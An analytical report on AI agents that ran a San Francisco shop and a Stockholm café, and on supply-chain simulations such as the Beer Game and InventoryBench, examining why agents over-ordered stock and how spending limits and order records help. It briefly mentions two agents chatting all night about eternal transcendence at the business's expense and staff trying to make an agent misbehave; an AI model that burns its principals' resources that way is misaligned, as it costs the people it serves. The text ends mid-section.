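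Accounts differ on how freely Luna could buy. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written under Luna's name 13 days after the opening, states that no human approved the agent's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, visited in September and thought that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but some of Luna's purchases suggest that nobody checked its orders closely before they went out.

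The candles are the best-known example because of the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). "Too many" could mean too many kinds of candle or too many of the same one. A Ukrainian summary of the story, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, says Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. If it bought six each of twenty scents, for example, it chose too wide a range, and it could have done so without placing any order that looked large. If it kept buying the same candle, it may have had no record of its earlier orders or failed to check them.

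None of these accounts establishes a cause. The online claim that Luna mistook a brief spike in candle sales for a trend is speculation. Bloomberg's story appeared on 23 April, in the same month that the shop opened, so there was hardly any sales history to compare a spike against. A dated list of Luna's orders, deliveries and sales would probably show the cause. If each large order followed a jump in sales, Luna probably misread demand. If Luna reordered candles that were still on their way, the next step would be to check whether the first order was still in its context window at the time. That would show whether Luna ignored the pending delivery or had lost track of it.

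The toilet covers are easier to interpret. Luna ordered 1,000 of them for the staff bathroom and then put the 999 left over on the shop floor. No customer had asked for any, so a demand forecast played no part. The likeliest mistake is that Luna never compared the quantity with how fast the staff would use it. A useful measure for this is weeks of cover, which is the inventory position divided by normal weekly demand. If the staff get through 20 covers a week, 1,000 covers last 50 weeks. (It is also possible that the supplier sold them only in large packs, in which case a year's supply may have been cheap and harmless.)

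Putting the surplus on sale could make things worse, because the stock records would then list 999 toilet covers from a mistaken office-supply order as goods the shop meant to sell. If a few customers bought them as souvenirs of an odd shop, an agent that restocks whatever sells might order more.

Luna did have trouble with memory in other tasks. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules. The policy was still on record, but Luna hadn't looked for it. A file of past orders likewise won't prevent duplicates if the agent has to remember to open it, so the software should show the agent the open orders whenever it is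 about to buy.

Luna also had incomplete information about the shop. It watches the shop through cameras and photos, and it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked for someone to pick it up. According to Slashdot, a clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Even with a perfect memory and a good forecast, an agent in that position could order too much because nobody had counted the stock.

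The shop has lost money, but over-ordering can explain only part of the loss. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Rent is $7,500 a month, so if Luna's budget covers it, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the missing $40,000. In April, when the shop was about $13,000 down, Luna estimated that it needed to take around $500 a day to break even. Five months later, the SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. People, rather than Luna, made the largest commitment in the business, which was three years of rent totaling $270,000.

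### The café that forgot its orders

The café in Stockholm has produced the clearest evidence of an agent losing its memory. Andon Labs opened it in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini. Mona handled hiring, suppliers and stock, while human baristas made the coffee. PBS's *The barista is human* lists some of Mona's purchases: 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café, and canned tomatoes that the café used in none of its dishes.

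Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PBS that the ordering problems were likely due to Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. Suppose a café uses 500 napkins a week, and on Monday a barista reports that they are running low. The agent orders 2,000. Over the next few days it exchanges hundreds of messages with staff, suppliers and job applicants, and Monday's order drops out of the window. On Friday the napkins still haven't arrived, and the barista mentions them again. The agent finds no sign of an order and buys another 2,000, then does the same the next week. It has now ordered 6,000 napkins, enough for twelve weeks.

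In this example the agent judges demand correctly every time, and each order would have been sensible on its own. It would help to have ordinary software calculate the inventory position from the order records, so that on Friday the agent sees that 2,000 napkins are on the way. A cumulative limit, which caps the total of all orders in a period, including unpaid ones, would stop the repetition even if the agent remembered nothing. A better forecast would not help, and neither would a limit on each order, since all three are the same modest size. A larger context window would delay the problem, but in a business that runs for years the old orders would eventually drop out.

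Petersson's explanation deserves some weight because Andon Labs can read Mona's logs, but he said "likely". It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the 6,000 napkins came in one order or several. If it was a single order, the agent misjudged the quantity and memory wasn't the cause.

Some of Mona's other purchases clearly have different causes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because Mona had hardly any history to forget in the first week. It either lacked information about the café's equipment or didn't use it when ordering the eggs. A spending limit would have helped little, because eggs are cheap.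 A check that every ingredient belongs to a dish on the menu would have caught both the eggs and the canned tomatoes.

Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes, which keep for years but are no good in a fresh sandwich. The ordinary solution would have been to order fresh tomatoes more often and in smaller quantities.

Mona ordered far too much bread on some days, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The missed deadlines were a scheduling failure, which a reminder or a standing order would fix. The excess could have come from a bad forecast, a forgotten order or an attempt to make up for the day before, and nothing published so far shows which. A tight spending limit would have reduced the wasted bread but would not have prevented the days without sandwiches.

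The staff created their own control, a shelf called the Hall of Shame where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases. It made mistakes obvious but couldn't prevent an order.

### From too much food to none

Early reports on the café's finances differed. In mid-May, the trade publication PYMNTS ran a story titled *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) was less positive that month, reporting that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so the napkins don't explain the whole fall of more than $16,000.

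Trade has been poor since. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of them, Mona's token costs (what the café pays for the language model to read and write text) equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. SFGate reported that revenue at Andon Market also lagged far behind the cost of running Luna. A limit on purchase orders would not cover this spending, because the agent incurs it just by working. In Anthropic's office, for example, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes talked to each other all night about eternal transcendence. Companies need a separate cap on the agent's running costs.

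By November the café seems to have swung from buying too much food to buying almost none. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from a Vietnamese news site, reports that unsold pastries went to waste over the summer and that Mona responded by ending all orders for pastries and fresh food. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista described groups of office workers and families who came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. (The article dates the café's launch to June, about two months late, so its details call for some caution.)

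If the report is right, Mona was wrong to aim for zero waste, which a café can achieve by stocking nothing. Suppose a pastry costs the café $1.50 and sells for $4. One more pastry is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it is above 1.50/4, or 37.5%. A café that follows this rule will throw pastries away quite often and still earn more than one that never wastes any.

The mistake is also hard to detect. As in a stockout, the till records no sales, but here that could continue indefinitely, because an agent that relies on sales records would have no reason to reorder. Spending limits and approval thresholds don't prevent this, because they apply only when an agent tries to buy something. A company that uses agents for restocking would also need an alarm for goods the agent has stopped ordering.

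### How much carries over to a large company

The evidence from these small shops is too limited to answer some questions. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a full list of orders, so outsiders can't work out how often the agents made mistakes. The 120 eggs may have been one bad order among ten or among five hundred. There was also no matching shop run by a human manager for comparison, and many new cafés run by people lose money too.

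The customers were unusual as well. Anthropic's employees tried from the start to make Claudius misbehave, and according to Luna's post, some people visited Andon Market out of curiosity about the AI. Such demand is a poor guide to how an agent would interpret an established chain's sales. Simulations such as Vending-Bench avoid this problem, because researchers can run the same business many times and count the failures. But Anthropic thinks simulations have limits, and it set up the office shop partly to encounter situations that nobody had thought to simulate, of which the onion contract was probably one.

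Small budgets also limit the damage. Mona could not have lost much more than $21,000 before the money ran out. A large company has credit, so an agent there could keep repeating an order long after a café would have had to stop.

In other respects a large company is better protected. It usually has a purchasing system that lists every open order, and an agent that must consult the list can't easily forget one. But the list doesn't help if the data behind it are wrong. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company used an AI-powered system to count stock in its coffee shops and dropped it after nine months. The system miscounted and slowed the baristas down. It did not buy anything, but an agent that ordered from its counts would have bought the wrong amounts. A large warehouse also has no equivalent of the Hall of Shame. Staff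 there would be less likely to notice 6,000 unneeded napkins than baristas in a small café, because the napkins would be only a few boxes on a high shelf.

Newer models will probably avoid many of these particular errors. Claudius did better after its upgrades, though it got better tools at the same time. Mona kept losing money after the switch to OpenAI's model, but the café had no food to sell, which would be a problem for any manager. In September, Andon Labs released a research preview, with a waiting list, of Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a browser. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people judge its experiments, and its customers' businesses may soon provide evidence from outside its own shops.

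The lesson about AI approvers is the most likely to apply to businesses of any size. A large company may well run all its agents on one model because that is cheaper and simpler. Its approver would also handle far more requests than Seymour Cash did, for much larger sums.

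## Language models in the Beer Game and the effect of a hard budget

Much of the research on language models as buyers uses the Beer Game, a simulation that business schools have taught with for decades. Researchers can run the game repeatedly to see whether a result recurs, which nobody can do with the first months of Mona's café, when it ended up with 6,000 napkins.

### Four firms and one change in demand

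The game has four firms in a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the firms may not talk to each other. In the version that Long and colleagues gave to language models, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

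People usually play the Beer Game badly, and in 1989 Sterman attributed this to their neglect of goods already on order. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed the usual commercial causes of the bullwhip effect from the game. Order swings still became larger further up the supply chain, partly because players continued to neglect goods on order.

Some large orders are correct, however. If a retailer's target covers the three-week delay and weekly demand doubles from 4 cases to 8, the target rises from 12 cases to 24. The retailer should then order 20 cases once, 8 for that week's demand and 12 to reach the new target, and 8 a week after that. The wholesaler receives orders of 4, 4, 20, 8 and 8. If its target also covers three weeks, it would respond to the order for 20 by ordering 32 if it knew that customers now buy 8 cases a week, but it will order 68 if it takes 20 as the new weekly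 level.

In the demand pattern used for the tests, customer demand rises from 4 cases and never goes back, so a retailer that doubles its regular order has read its customers correctly. Only the firms further up the chain see a temporary spike. High costs in the game are therefore better evidence of overreaction and unstable decisions than of an agent mistaking a spike for a trend. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, describes a game that goes wrong after a short-term uptick in demand, which does not match the customer demand in the tests.

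### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues assigned one agent to each of the four firms and ran all four agents on the same language model. They ran the 25-week game thirty times per model without changing the instructions or the demand. The table shows the total cost for all four firms.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
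| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The agents' average costs were well below those of student teams at Georgia Tech, which played under the same conditions. But the student average depends heavily on a few very costly games. Seven student teams played for 25 weeks, and Long and colleagues left out one whose costs reached almost 80,000. The other six had costs between 1,582.50 and 14,755. Their average is about 6,240, although Long and colleagues print 6,739. Four of the six had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. Qwen-3 4B, a very small model by current standards, averaged about the same as the best student team.

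The choice of model mattered more than anything else Long and colleagues varied. In 20-week games, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The article for managers attributes the improvement to how newer models reason. These models often used an order-up-to rule, while older ones often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders. But skill at a single ordering decision doesn't seem to be enough. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and a light version of Gemini 2.5 avoided the usual human biases when ordering for one selling period, but did poorly against the bullwhip effect.

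Giving the agents more information did not reliably help. Sharing current customer demand with all four firms lowered costs for every model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues report that information about stock on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, but they give no figures for this.

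That last result is relevant to the café, where one remedy for forgotten napkin orders was to show the agent its open orders. The standard Beer Game instructions list only the last order and the last delivery, and including stock on order is optional. With a three-week delay, an agent needs that figure or a good memory to know what is coming. If agents often order worse when they see stock on order, a company should probably display open orders and also have ordinary software subtract them from the quantity an agent proposes.

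### Why identical games end differently

The differences between runs grow as orders move up the chain. In week 15 of the Qwen-3 4B games, the retailer's order was almost the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip".

The classical bullwhip effect is about how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip is about how much its order for a given week varies between repeated games with the same demand. For firm k in week t, the ratio is

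Ψₖ(t) = (variance across runs of firm k's order) / (variance across runs of its customer's order).

Suppose that in four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so the ratio is 16. A ratio above 1 means that orders vary more between runs at the wholesaler than at the retailer. Agent bullwhip can also grow over time within one firm, when its orders vary more between runs in week 16 than in week 15. Software that follows a fixed formula may cause a large classical bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip, because it places the same orders in every run.

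Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases a week for the whole game to separate the agents' own variation from their response to customers. The best policy was to keep ordering 4, but the orders still differed between runs. The differences were slight at the retailer and much larger further up the supply chain and later in the game. A retailer with constant sales could therefore still send its suppliers erratic orders if it used such an agent.

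A simple model explains how small errors become large ones. Suppose every firm uses an order-up-to rule with exponential smoothing, but each week its agent sets the target slightly too high or too low at random, with variance σ². An error of one case adds one case to this week's order and takes one off next week's, so even the retailer's orders vary by 2σ². Each firm further up the chain multiplies the variance it receives by at least

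Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ),

and adds random errors of its own. Here λ is the smoothing weight and θ is the number of weeks the target covers. With a weight of 0.3 and four weeks, Γ is about 5.1, the same ratio as in Chen and colleagues' formula. The variance is then at least 2σ² at the retailer, 12σ² at the wholesaler, 64σ² at the distributor and roughly 330σ² at the factory. A typical error of one case in each firm's target would make the factory's orders vary by about 18 cases. The model allows negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its formula, so the numbers show only how fast random errors can build up.

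Long and colleagues sampled the model 10 or 100 times for every order and used the most common answer, but neither sample size made the runs more alike. Taking the median gave similar results.

They explain this partly by the models' systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog, which a vote repeats. Those mistakes would explain high costs but not differences between runs, since the same mistake in every run would produce the same orders, so the votes must not have removed all the randomness. This could happen if the model is almost equally likely to answer 8, 12 or 20, because the winner could then change from one set of 100 samples to the next. The supply chain would amplify any remaining differences. Asking the same model for a second opinion is therefore a poor check on an unusual order.

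### What the hard budget changed

Long and colleagues also gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded the money left. A firm that runs out of beer may try to place a huge order, and the budget limits its size. In purchasing-control terms, this was a cumulative limit enforced when each order was placed.

| Model | Weeks | Mean cost without budget | Mean cost with budget | Change |
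|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% |
| Qwen, small model | 20 | 728 | 708 | −3% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 25 | 1,585 | about 1,240 | −22% |

Long and colleagues attribute the 3% reduction to Qwen-3 4B, but their detailed results list that row as Qwen2.5 3B, a different model. In the 25-week games, which are clearly labelled, the budget cut Qwen-3 4B's mean cost by 22%, reduced the variation between runs from 26% of the mean to 12%, and lowered the cost of the worst run by 45%, to roughly 1,570. Even a good model can therefore need a limit, although the 3% figure alone might suggest otherwise. Swings have more time to build up in a longer game, and real companies order for far longer than 25 weeks.

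For Llama 4 Maverick, the budget reduced the variation in cost between runs from 46% of the mean to 37%. The 46% is lower than the 52% in the earlier table because it comes from the 20-week games. Since the mean also fell, the standard deviation dropped by more than half, from about 960 to 460. A company would still struggle to plan around costs that vary by 37%.

Even with the budget, GPT-4o mini had higher costs than the average student team, which spent 3,207 over 20 weeks. When the agents had a budget, also telling them current customer demand sometimes lowered costs further. Llama 4 Maverick's mean cost fell to 1,063, but GPT-5 mini's only fell from 1,608 to 1,596.

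Rewording the instructions was a less reliable control than limiting orders. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with the more specific goal of minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but GPT-5 mini's mean cost rose by 22% in their results.

In the 25-week games, the budget equalled twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in that time, so if each case uses up one unit of the budget, a firm could order 368. This leaves room for several very large orders, including the 80 cases in one week that an AI-run factory ordered in another company's test. The budget worked surprisingly well for such a generous limit, possibly because the agents knew about it. Their instructions include a place for budget information, so some of the benefit may have come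 from agents ordering more cautiously, and some from blocked orders. A test that hides the limit from the agents would separate the two.

Long and colleagues also knew future demand when they chose the budget, but a real company would not. If customers had moved to 20 cases a week instead of 8, they would have wanted 436 cases, and a limit of 368 would have stopped firms from meeting that demand. If demand had stayed at 4, the same limit would have offered hardly any protection, because a firm could have ordered more than three times what it needed. A company that sets such a limit from a forecast therefore has to revise it when demand really changes, so it still has to recognise a lasting shift.

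A real business has no final week either, so a budget for 25 weeks would have to become a limit for each month or quarter, or a rolling limit on orders over the past few weeks. If the limit resets on the first of the month, an agent could spend one month's allowance on the 31st and the next month's a day later. The article for managers suggests two other limits, capping the size of each order and stopping new orders once stock passes a threshold, but it gives no results for either.

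### Training the agents to order

Repeated sampling doesn't change how a model tends to order, so Long and colleagues also trained one, Qwen-3 4B, with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model plays a group of games, and the training software scores each order based on the costs that follow. The software compares that score with the scores for the same firm's orders in the same week of the other games, then makes the better orders more likely.

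Training the model worked better than the budget. The mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353, while the variation between runs dropped from 26% of the mean to 13%. Even without a budget, no firm ordered 100 or more cases in any week. Adding the budget to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

The model never saw the step from 4 to 8 cases during training, so it hadn't just memorised the game. It trained on random demand whose average stayed the same throughout each game, usually between 5 and 20 cases, so a busy week was almost no help in predicting the next. A model trained this way might learn to ignore all unusual weeks, which would be a mistake for a company whose demand does shift. This model handled the step well, but a single jump to a level that was common in its training is a fairly easy test.

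When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four firms, using only that firm's costs, the extreme orders remained and total costs were much higher than with the untrained model. They conclude that good training needs cost information from the whole chain. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because the successful version also scored each order by the ordering firm's own costs. It differed by pooling the experience of all four firms in one shared model, and this training in every role may have mattered more than information about the total cost.

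Pooling is hard to arrange in either case. A retailer can't normally train its agent on its wholesaler's orders and costs, and a company that rents a model such as GPT-5 mini can't access the parameters this training would change. Most companies that buy from independent suppliers will therefore have to rely on limits. A group that owns its warehouses and factories could try both pooling and limits.

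### Tests with other models and players

The models that Long and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (Happily Labs, June 2026) reported an apparently opposite result. Claude Opus 4.8 designed a Beer Game with the same step in demand from 4 to 8, and 16 agents running on a smaller, faster model played it as four teams. Over 32 weeks, these teams had an average cost of 4,709, 2.6 times the average of two human teams.

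Orders followed much the same pattern as in Long and colleagues' experiments. The largest weekly order averaged 16 cases for the retailers, 32 for the wholesalers, 54 for the distributors and 59 for the factories, and one factory ordered 80. In the team with the highest costs, the retailer's orders stayed close to real demand, while the distributor's and factory's swung between almost nothing and 80 cases. The distributor and factory were trying to clear backlogs that their own earlier orders had helped to create.

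The two studies seem to have reached opposite results mainly because their human players differed. Happily Labs charged exactly twice as much for stock and backlogs as Long and colleagues did. At the lower rates, its AI teams would have cost about 2,350 over 32 weeks, less than GPT-5 mini's average over 25. Its human teams were very good, with costs only 23% above those of a chain that passes customer demand upwards unchanged, and some of them included people who had played before. The experiment was also a single session, and its agents kept no memory of their strategy between weeks. The company sells tools for measuring how information moves between people, so it benefits from the finding that isolated agents coordinate badly.

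*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September. The agent plays only the retailer, and the other three firms follow fixed equations. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 in the second week and stays there. With plain step-by-step reasoning, GLM-5.2's total cost over 25 weeks was 21,200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 46,700, compared with 25,400 for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.

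Five of the seven methods that Yang and colleagues tried with DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the same total cost of 46,700, including one in which several copies of the model debate each order. The agents may have settled on the same simple rule, such as ordering whatever customers had just bought, which would never clear the backlog from the first weeks after the jump in demand. If so, they ordered too little, which no spending limit can fix. This explanation is a guess, because Yang and colleagues publish total costs but not weekly orders. Giving the model an external memory of its earlier reasoning cut the cost to 29,900, but the same memory raised GLM-5.2's cost from 21,200 to 25,000. A company can't assume that a newer model or an added memory will improve its ordering, and should test the exact combination it plans to use.

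Instructions can also make agents buy too much. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, told some agents to avoid risk and prioritise safe stock levels. These agents ordered too much and produced the strongest bullwhip effect, while agents told to balance the cost of stock against the cost of shortages produced the weakest. A manager who tells a purchasing agent never to run out of stock is probably encouraging large orders without realising it.

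*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents misread a spike in demand. Customers buy a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each week, and the agents know this. A week of 8 is therefore chance, and the sensible response is to replace what customers bought and leave the stock target unchanged. In 32 games of 20 weeks for each set-up, orders still became more variable up the chain, with both DeepSeek and GPT models. Customer demand has a variance of about 6.7, while the median variance of orders was 13.9 with GPT-5 and 23.1 with the older GPT-4.1. These figures don't show whether the agents mistook busy weeks for a trend or overlooked beer already on its way.

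Letting the agents see the other firms' stock and backlogs reduced the variance for all four models. This seems to conflict with Long and colleagues' finding that such information often made results worse, although the two studies used different demand and mostly different models. Human teams in earlier versions of the experiment had similar medians but far higher averages, because a few of them placed extremely large orders. Across nine experiments on business decisions, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) similarly found that language models, none of them reasoning models, usually reproduced the direction of human biases but not the spread of human answers. Simulated buyers are therefore a doubtful guide to how large a human buyer's worst order might be.

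## Telling a lasting change from noise: the InventoryBench tests

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents mistake a temporary spike in demand for a lasting shift, which the Beer Game tests poorly. They built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems in which some changes in demand last, some are temporary and some are random.

Each problem concerns one product. For 720 problems, Baek and colleagues generated 50 periods of demand from ten patterns, such as a steady average with random noise, a sudden lasting rise or a gradual decline. The other 600 use H&M's weekly sales of 200 fashion products in 2019. The buyer starts with no stock and five past demand figures, places an order each period, and loses any sale that the stock can't cover. Depending on the problem, orders arrive immediately, arrive after four periods, or vary at random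 between arriving after one, two or three periods and never arriving. The profit on a unit is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of keeping it for one period.

### The score and the four arrangements

The score compares what the buyer earned with the most that anyone could earn from the same demand:

score = (profit on units sold − cost of holding leftover stock) / (profit from selling every unit that customers wanted).

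Suppose a unit earns $4 when it sells and costs $1 a period to keep, and customers want 100 units in each of 50 periods. Selling all 5,000 units with none left over in any period would earn $20,000. A buyer who sells 4,500 units and has an average of 60 left at the end of each period earns $18,000 − $3,000 = $15,000, and scores $15,000 / $20,000 = 0.75.

This score is lenient towards buyers who order too much. Baek and colleagues count any overall loss as zero, so a buyer who loses a large sum scores the same as one who breaks even. Buyers also pay only for storage on unsold goods, even those left at the end, whereas a real company owes its supplier the full price.

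The standard formula in the tests is an order-up-to rule that forecasts from the plain average of all demand so far, so it reacts slowly to any change. It caps each order at the average demand for one period plus 1.645 standard deviations. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, the cap is 141 units.

Baek and colleagues compared four ways of placing the orders:

- Formula alone: the formula sets every order.
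- Model alone: a language model chooses the quantity from the stock, delivery and demand records, the costs, and for H&M products also the date and a product description.
- Model revises: the model sees the formula's recommendation and a list of its weaknesses, and may change the order.
- Model forecasts: the model estimates future demand, how variable it is and how long delivery will take, and the formula calculates the order from these estimates.

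The model starts afresh each period, but it can pass notes to the next period about changes it classifies as lasting. Baek and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini.

### Good at trends, poor at steady demand

The table gives Gemini's average scores when orders arrive immediately or after four periods. Each figure for a generated pattern averages 48 problems.

| Demand | Formula alone | Model alone | Model revises | Model forecasts |
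|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden lasting rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden lasting fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Downward trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Change in variability | 0.706 | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Regular cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Two changes in a row | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
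| Temporary spike or dip | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Demand that depends on the previous period | 0.756 | 0.637 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

Gemini's forecasts helped most when demand kept moving in one direction. On upward trends, they raised the formula's score from 0.626 to 0.791. But the formula is easy to beat on these trends because it forecasts with a plain average of all past periods. In one of the four upward trends, average demand grows from 100 to 5,000, and the formula's forecast stays far below current demand. Exponential smoothing would keep up better, but Baek and colleagues didn't test it. They acknowledge that statistical methods can detect shifts and trends, but argue that no single off-the-shelf method handles all ten patterns.

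With the H&M products, Gemini could also use the date and the description. It predicted that demand for a swimwear brief would rise in March because spring was beginning, and in November it described the product as deep in its off-season. But Baek and colleagues left out products with large price changes, so these problems hardly test whether a model would mistake a promotion for growth.

On problems with temporary spikes and dips, Gemini's forecasts raised the formula's score from 0.651 to 0.668, while GPT-5 Mini's lowered it slightly, to 0.639. These changes in demand last ten periods, and in two of the four variants demand then settles at a new level. Ordering more is sensible early in a ten-period surge, but it is hard to stop early enough that the last large orders don't arrive after the surge ends. With immediate delivery, Gemini's forecasts raised the average score from 0.830 to 0.862.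 With a four-period delay, they made almost no difference (0.475 against 0.472), and Gemini alone scored only 0.359. The tests therefore give little reason to think a language model would protect a company with slow deliveries from over-ordering after a spike.

### A shift that never happened

Baek and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score on stable demand partly to its tendency to mistake random variation for a lasting change. In one problem, demand varied randomly around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Demand was 122, 121 and 145 in periods 7 to 9. Gemini estimated that the average had risen to 130 or more, recorded a "demand regime shift at Period 9" in its notes, and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Actual demand was 115, followed by 89, 102, 73 and 63 over the next four periods.

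In such a series, a figure of 145 or more should turn up about twice in 50 periods. If deliveries took four periods, the target would cover five periods of demand, so a forecast of 145 instead of 100 would raise it by 225 units. The formula's cap would spread that increase over several orders, but an agent that orders alone has no such cap.

The notes prolonged the mistake. Gemini's instructions were to be conservative and record only sustained changes backed by evidence, but it recorded a shift after one high figure. In period 12 it lowered its estimate of the new average to about 113, and in period 14 it described a "cooling of the earlier demand spike". The passages that Baek and colleagues quote never mention that the figures might have been noise all along. A purchasing agent with a permanent memory could keep such a note for months, so each note about a change in demand probably needs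 an expiry date or a later check against sales.

Gemini was more careful when the change was real. In another problem, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16, and the first reading was 273. Gemini treated this as either an outlier or the start of a shift. After the next period's reading of 170, it treated the shift as real and planned for about 220. Two readings were enough because the average had jumped by four standard deviations. In the stable series, Gemini had treated a single modest reading as a shift, so it doesn't seem to apply a consistent standard of evidence.

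False shifts explain only part of the gap between Gemini's 0.653 and the formula's 0.802. When Gemini supplied the forecast and the formula set the order, a false shift could still distort the forecast, but the score was only 0.022 lower than the formula's own. Most of the loss probably arises when Gemini turns a forecast into an order. More than half of the gap comes from problems with a four-period delivery delay in which keeping a unit for one period costs as much as selling it earns. On those problems, Gemini alone scored 0.015 and the formula 0.519. Baek and colleagues report that language models can struggle to keep track of goods on order, a difficulty that matters only when deliveries take time.

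Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, measured overreaction in a forecasting task that involved no stock or orders. They gave Qwen3-32B a series of 40 past values and asked it to predict the next two. In some series a shock disappeared at once, and in others it faded slowly or lasted for good. The model overreacted in every kind of series, but most when shocks disappeared at once. In those series, every 10 units of upward revision went with a forecast about 4.6 units too high on average, compared with 2.6 units when shocks lasted for good. People made the same mistake in an earlier version of the experiment.

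These results partly match an older hypothesis about human forecasters. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kremer and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people overreact when lasting changes are small compared with the noise, and underreact when they are large. A shop with steady sales therefore has the most reason to worry about an agent that overreacts to short-term changes in sales.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts, for a few hundred dollars. The remaining overreaction was not statistically significant. They could calculate the correct forecasts because they knew the equation behind each series. A shop doesn't know the equation behind its demand, but it could train a model on what customers went on to buy, much as Gao and colleagues used actual returns in a second exercise with share prices.

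### When orders never arrive

Across all 1,320 problems, Gemini scored highest, at 0.538, when it revised the formula's orders. It scored 0.501 when it forecast for the formula and 0.494 alone, while the formula alone scored 0.445. Revising came out ahead because of the problems with random deliveries, where the formula keeps counting missing orders as stock on the way. On these problems, the formula alone scored 0.154, while Gemini scored 0.385 when it revised the formula's orders and 0.353 alone.

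In one example with an H&M strap top, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in its inventory position. Gemini reduced the figure to 390 because several shipments were at least four periods old and had never arrived, and it ordered 210 units.

In InventoryBench, an order that hasn't arrived within three periods never will, so an agent is right to stop counting those goods and order replacements. A real shipment may just be late, in which case the replacement is a duplicate. Removing the missing goods from a stock calculation doesn't cancel the original purchase order, so the company may have to pay for both. An agent in a real company should ask the supplier what happened before it reorders.

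### Too much stock, whatever it costs

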